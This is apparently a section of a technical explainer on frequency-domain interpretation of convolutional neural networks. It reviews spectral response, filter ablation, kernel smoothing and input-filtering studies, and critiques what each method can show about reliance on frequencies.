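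If a filter's magnitude response rises in proportion to frequency, then on photographs its output power is about the same at all frequencies and its pattern falls as one over frequency. The same filter could therefore be described as high-pass by its response, neutral by its output power or low-pass by its pattern. The response describes the filter, the output power describes the input to the next step, and the pattern suggests which part of the data the output represents. Comparing the pattern with that of an untrained filter on the same data would show how much of it comes from the data alone.

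### The frequency response of a whole network

A whole classifier has no frequency response in the strict sense, because its output for a wave isn't a wave of the same frequency. But a network behaves almost linearly for small changes around a given input. Stamatescu and McDonnell (2018), in *Diagnosing Convolutional Neural Networks using their Spectral Response*, used this near-linearity to define a spectral response for whole networks.

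They first run the network on an image x₀ and note the score z of the winning class. Backpropagation, the method that normally computes gradients for training, then gives the derivative g of this score with respect to every input pixel. For a small change δ,

z(x₀ + δ) ≈ z(x₀) + Σ g[n] δ[n], summed over all pixels n.

If δ is a wave of small height ε and frequency ω, the score changes by at most about ε|G(ω)|, where G is the Fourier transform of g. The actual change depends on the wave's position. Stamatescu and McDonnell divide |G| by the score, to compare networks with different confidence, and plot the result in decibels. At −20 dB, a wave of height 1 in the network's input could change the score by up to about 10% of its value.

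Their example, a network made of one 7×7 Gaussian blur and a ReLU, shows how this response depends on the image. At a position where the blurred image is positive, the derivative is the blur filter, so the spectral response is the filter's ordinary low-pass response. Where the ReLU has set the output to zero, the derivative is zero everywhere, and so is the spectral response.

Stamatescu and McDonnell then compared 18 ImageNet networks, with top-5 error rates from 6.7% to 19.6%. The test input was a single bright pixel on a black background, which contains all frequencies equally. They found the spectra difficult to summarise with a measure such as bandwidth, so they recorded only the highest point, which they call the maximum gain. The most accurate networks tended to have a maximum gain above −20 dB and the least accurate ones a lower gain, so better networks were generally more sensitive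 to small changes in this image. The better networks also differed in depth and design, so the comparison doesn't show that high gain causes accuracy.

The maximum gain was more useful for following the training of a single network. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it revealed several problems:

- Large fluctuations throughout training meant that the learning rate was too high.
- A slow rise that never levelled off meant that the learning rate was too low or training too short.
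- A flat curve that later began to fluctuate meant that the network was overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 run this happened around the 27th pass through the data, as the error on held-out images began to rise.

Stamatescu and McDonnell suggest using the gain when no held-out data is available. The gain doesn't detect underfitting, and its absolute value isn't reliable for comparing designs. One also has to try a few learning rates to see how much fluctuation is normal.

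The spectral response can also be weak at frequencies that the network needs to recognise the object. When the network is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the image barely alter the probability it assigns, so the derivative is close to zero at every frequency. Using the score before it is converted to a probability would avoid this problem, but the response would still describe only small changes to one image.

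### Changing the filters

The most direct way to find out whether a network relies on a filter is to change the filter and measure the effect. Some results agree with the frequency response plots. When Vieting and colleagues removed filters from a speech recogniser, removing those with the sharpest responses had a large effect, while removing the flattest had little. Other results don't agree with the plots. Networks with frozen random filters can classify photographs about as well as ordinary networks if they have enough filters to recombine. Togawa and Jin'no removed whole kernels, which also mixes the effect of frequency with that of weight size.

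Frija-Altarac and Toews kept only the three lowest cosine components of every 3×3 kernel in trained VGG16 and ResNet50 networks. ImageNet accuracy fell sharply, even though those components hold most of the kernels' energy. They then retrained only these components for eight passes, and both networks recovered to above 92% of their original accuracy. The trained networks therefore relied on the discarded components, but they could learn to recover most of their accuracy without them.

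Frija-Altarac and Toews also trained VGG16 from scratch on CIFAR-100 with different sets of components. They report 73.0% accuracy with all nine components and the following accuracies with the other sets.

| Lowest components | Trained with only these | Trained without these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the constant) | 32.5% | 65.7% |
| 3 (with the two slopes) | 66.6% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 68.2% | 48.4% |
| 6 | 71.6% | 30.6% |
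| 8 | 72.9% | 2.7% |

A network using only the three lowest components reaches 91% of the full accuracy, and one using only the other six reaches 73%. Frija-Altarac and Toews describe the lowest three as accounting for 91% of the accuracy, but the two sets can partly replace each other, so neither figure measures how much an ordinary network depends on each set.

The network trained without the constant component is a good test of reading filters by their plots. All its kernels block a constant input, yet it still reaches 90% of the full accuracy. A likely reason is that each ReLU creates a new constant component.

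Jia, Bao and Ma (2019), in *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to control the mix of first-layer filters. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with an extra module that can open or close each first-layer channel. For some training images, they kept one range of frequencies plus the very lowest, weakened the rest, and rewarded the module for opening a chosen fraction of the channels. For example, if they kept only low frequencies and set the target to 20%, the network had to classify the image with about a fifth of its first-layer channels, which encouraged those filters to specialise in low frequencies. This produced first layers with mainly low-, medium- or high-frequency filters.

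The mixture had little effect on accuracy for clean images. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with blur, noise and other common distortions, average accuracy varied by about 2.1 percentage points between mixtures. So the histogram of filter frequencies was almost useless for predicting accuracy on clean images and slightly useful for distorted ones.

Even the small effect on robustness may not come from the filters. Jia and colleagues changed the training images along with the filter mixture, and training on images with missing frequencies could itself make a network more robust. Their largest gain in robustness, about 11% on average for ResNet-18, came from combining the method with random noise in the images' spectra, which also lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.22%. To isolate the filters' effect, one would have to train another network on the same altered images without controlling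 its channels.

The useful frequencies also depend on the task. *A Method for Identifying Origin of Digital Images* (2019) compared two ways of training a network to identify where an image came from. The more accurate network had first-layer filters that extracted more high frequencies and suppressed more of the image's content. Fine traces may well matter more than visible objects for this task. But the two training methods may have changed more than the filters, so the comparison doesn't prove that the filters caused the higher accuracy.

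### Smoothing the kernels

The slight changes to images that cause a network to misclassify them often contain high frequencies. According to Stamatescu and McDonnell, an early frequency analysis, *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015), proposed that networks are sensitive to such changes because their filters fail to suppress high frequencies, which lets small amounts of noise through.

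*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks that withstand adversarial attacks tended to have smoother kernels, in which neighbouring weights differ less. Smooth kernels respond weakly to high frequencies. Smoothing the kernels of a trained network, without retraining it, also made it more robust to some attacks, which is the effect expected from the filter plots.

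The paper limits the frequency argument to the first layer, because deeper kernels don't receive the image directly. In that layer, smoothing every kernel is almost the same as blurring the image and then applying the original kernels, because the order of convolutions doesn't change the result. The two differ only at the borders, or if the smoothed kernels are trimmed back to their original size. Smoothing therefore tests whether the network is vulnerable to high frequencies in its input, not whether particular filters are responsible.

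Networks can also be attacked through low frequencies, so a first layer that responds little to high frequencies doesn't show that the network is robust in general. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reviews two studies of such attacks. Guo and colleagues successfully attacked networks by changing only low frequencies, and Sharma and colleagues found that networks with leading defences were nearly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones.

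### Changing the input

Removing frequencies from the images tests all the network's layers together without changing the network. One takes the DFT of an image, keeps only the frequencies inside or outside a chosen circle, and transforms back. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) splits images into low- and high-frequency parts this way. If accuracy falls when a range of frequencies is missing, the network was probably using it.

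Such studies have found that networks use both low and high frequencies. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which high frequencies contributed substantially to accuracy, unlike in human vision. The success of low-frequency attacks shows that predictions also depend on low frequencies. First layers that contain both smooth colour blobs and fine stripes are broadly consistent with these findings, but a first layer of random filters would also pass both low and high frequencies.

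The size of the fall in accuracy is hard to compare with a filter plot, because removing two frequency ranges of equal area can remove very different amounts of contrast. In photographs, each doubling of frequency covers four times the area of the one before but contains about the same power. In a 32×32 image, for example, the ring from 8 to 16 cycles covers three quarters of the circle within the Nyquist frequency but holds only about a quarter of the variance in brightness between 1 and 16 cycles.

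A network may also fail because the altered images look unlike anything in its training data. Cutting off frequencies sharply creates ripples around edges, and removing the lowest ones changes the average brightness of whole regions. These changes alter which values ReLU sets to zero throughout the network. Retraining on the altered images avoids this problem, but the test then measures what a network can learn from the remaining frequencies, not what the original network used.

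To test one band of a multi-band filter, one would have to change the filter itself. In a first layer with 251-tap filters, for instance, one could remove one of a filter's two bands, keep the other, and measure the error without retraining. Adjusting the bias to keep the filter's average output after ReLU the same would ensure that a shift in that average didn't cause any increase in error. Removing a band of equal output power from a single-band filter would provide a comparison. In deeper layers, one would have to filter the feature maps, and *Deep Edge Filter* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely applied frequency filtering to a network's internal representations.
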